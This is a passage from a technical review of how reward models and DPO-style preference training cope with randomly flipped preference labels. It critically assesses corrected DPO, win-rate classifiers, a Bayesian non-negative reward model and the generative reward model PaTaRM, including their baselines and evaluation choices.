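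With limited data, this loss can make memorisation worse. At η = 30%, its second term is −0.75m, so the gradient pushing each margin m towards the recorded label is always at least 0.75 in size, however large the margin becomes. A network that can fit individual labels will keep increasing those margins, including on flipped pairs.

Nishimori and colleagues gave a corrected version of DPO the true flip rate, and it did no better than ordinary DPO. At η = 30%, its win rate was 81.0% on HH-RLHF and 56.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 81.5% and 57.0% for ordinary DPO. However, the formula in their appendix has a plus sign where the correction needs a minus. That would turn it into a form of label smoothing, which trains towards probabilities below 100%. If their code has the same sign, they did not test the correction.

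Outside an experiment, a developer can only estimate the flip rate. For HH-RLHF, the midpoint of Wu's estimate is 12.5%, while assuming equally reliable annotators implies 24.5%. Using the higher rate nearly triples the correction, from 0.17m to 0.48m. Relabelling 500 pairs would reduce the sampling error to about 2 percentage points, but only if the new labels are reliable. Real errors also cluster on particular kinds of pairs, so even an accurate average rate would be wrong for many pairs.

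Developers can use the ramp and sigmoid losses without knowing the flip rate, which is a considerable practical advantage. R3M doesn't require the flip rate either, but developers have to choose λ, and the best value may depend on how noisy the labels are.

### Scoring responses one at a time

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proposes a different approach, in which an ordinary classifier looks at one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. With a logistic classifier, the loss for a pair is

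−log σ(r(x, preferred)) − log(1 − σ(r(x, rejected)))

If the loss doesn't depend on the difference between the two scores, each response's score reflects how often responses like it win. When a response wins a share w of its comparisons, flipping each label with probability η changes that share to η + (1 − 2η)w. For η < 1/2, this preserves the order of all responses, including those that annotators never compared directly.

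In the earlier example with responses A, B, C and D, flipping 30% of the labels made the Bradley-Terry model wrongly rank B above A. Without flips, A wins 99% of its comparisons and B wins 92%. With flips, A wins 70% and B wins 67%, so a classifier would still rank A first. But win rates also depend on the opponents, so even with perfect labels, a classifier would overrate a mediocre response that can win most of its comparisons because its opponents are worse.

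The paper's simulated annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so its comparison of classifiers with Bradley-Terry models can't show which has the flatter curve under uniform flips.

### A better start without flips

Duan and colleagues replace the last layer of the reward model. Their Bayesian non-negative reward model computes the score as

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Each θ measures how strongly a feature is present in the response, and each Φ is that feature's weight across all responses. Neither can be negative. The model learns a probability distribution for each value instead of a single number, and training penalises distributions that depart from the initial assumption that most values are close to zero. This should favour a few useful features over many accidental ones, such as those that identify a single flipped pair.

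They trained Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, as both the new model and a standard Bradley-Terry model, using 40,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback dataset for two epochs at noise rates from 10 to 40%. They report that at 40% noise, the new model was up to 16.7% better than the Bradley-Terry model and did about as well as a Bradley-Terry model trained with only 10 to 20% noise.

Most of that advantage may have existed before they added noise. The table shows accuracy on the original labels.

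| Test set | Bradley-Terry | Non-negative model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, held-out pairs | 68.8% | 74.2% | 5.4 points |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 83.6% | 13.3 points |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 75.2% | 6.1 points |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 72.5% | 8.0 points |

Without added noise, the new model is 19% better in relative terms on HHH-Alignment, a test of whether responses are helpful, honest and harmless. If the 16.7% gain under 40% noise is also relative, the largest improvement is smaller with noise than without it. Showing that the curve is flatter would require comparing how far each model's accuracy falls from its own noise-free level.

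The new model also needs less data, which could explain much of its tolerance for noise. Duan and colleagues found that it matched, on RewardBench, a Bradley-Terry model trained on 20,000 pairs after training on only 1,000. If the 40% noise rate means that 40% of labels are flipped, 40,000 pairs carry as much information as 1,600 clean ones by the effective sample size rule. A model that does well with 1,000 clean pairs should therefore cope with 40% flips, even if it can't recognise wrong labels.

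The choice of base model matters about as much as the reward model's design. With the newer Gemma-2-2B-it, the standard Bradley-Terry model scores 74.5% on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, slightly more than the non-negative model built on the older Gemma. The non-negative model's gain over Bradley-Terry also shrinks to 2.7 points with the newer base.

### A model that writes its judgements

Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, tested a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes an assessment of a response and then gives it a score. It first learns to write such assessments from examples and then trains on preference pairs by reinforcement learning. For each pair, the model writes several assessments of both responses. An assessment of the preferred response earns a reward only if

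its score > the average score of the rejected response

The rule is reversed for an assessment of the rejected response. In one version, the reward is 1.2 for a gap of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger one. An assessment with the wrong format or no valid score receives a separate penalty.

Jian and colleagues retrained PaTaRM and a Bradley-Terry model with randomly flipped labels and tested both on RewardBench. At a flip rate of 50%, the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy fell to chance. PaTaRM's accuracy dropped at first but recovered.

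Labels flipped at a rate of 50% carry no information about the true preferences, so PaTaRM can't have learned those preferences from them. Any accuracy above chance must come from the model's earlier training or from luck on the test pairs. Jian and colleagues partly credit ranking ability that the model kept from its earlier fine-tuning.

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the base models for PaTaRM, already score 78.1% and 81.9% on RewardBench without any reward training. PaTaRM raises these scores to 84.3% and 87.2% with clean labels, so preference training adds only 5 or 6 points. A Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, starts with an untrained scoring layer and must learn to rank responses from the labels. The natural baseline for PaTaRM at a 50% flip rate is therefore its accuracy before preference training, not 50%.

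Keeping that ability is still an achievement, because Jian and colleagues report that a standard generative model, which compares both responses at once, collapsed at the same flip rate. They attribute the difference to PaTaRM's averaging over several assessments. The recovery may also come from PaTaRM's reward rule. With random labels, scoring either response higher earns a reward half the time, but a tie with the other response's average earns nothing. Training would then discourage ties without favouring either response, which could make the model's existing preferences clearer. The model could also recover by producing fewer invalid scores, since the format penalty doesn't depend on the labels.

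With clean labels, the Bradley-Terry models are more accurate than PaTaRM on RewardBench, scoring 86.3% with 8 billion parameters and 89.9% in the larger version. PaTaRM is more accurate on RM-Bench, by 8.4 and 9.4 points. So a developer with fairly accurate labels would choose between them for reasons other than robustness to flips.

Jian and colleagues also report that PaTaRM reached a higher peak accuracy with 10 to 20% of labels flipped than with none, while the Bradley-Terry model's peak declined steadily. They suggest that mild noise stops the model from relying on superficial shortcuts. But a peak is the best of many measurements, so it rises when accuracy fluctuates more, even if the average stays the same. With 20 independent checkpoints, raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 point would raise the expected peak by about 0.9 points. A better test would compare average accuracy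 over several seeds at a checkpoint fixed in advance.

The proposed explanation is also doubtful. Uniform flips weaken the evidence for shortcuts and for real quality by the same factor, and shortcuts are often easier to learn from weak evidence. In Wu's experiment, the link between score and response length grew stronger at flip rates of 10% and 20%, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.
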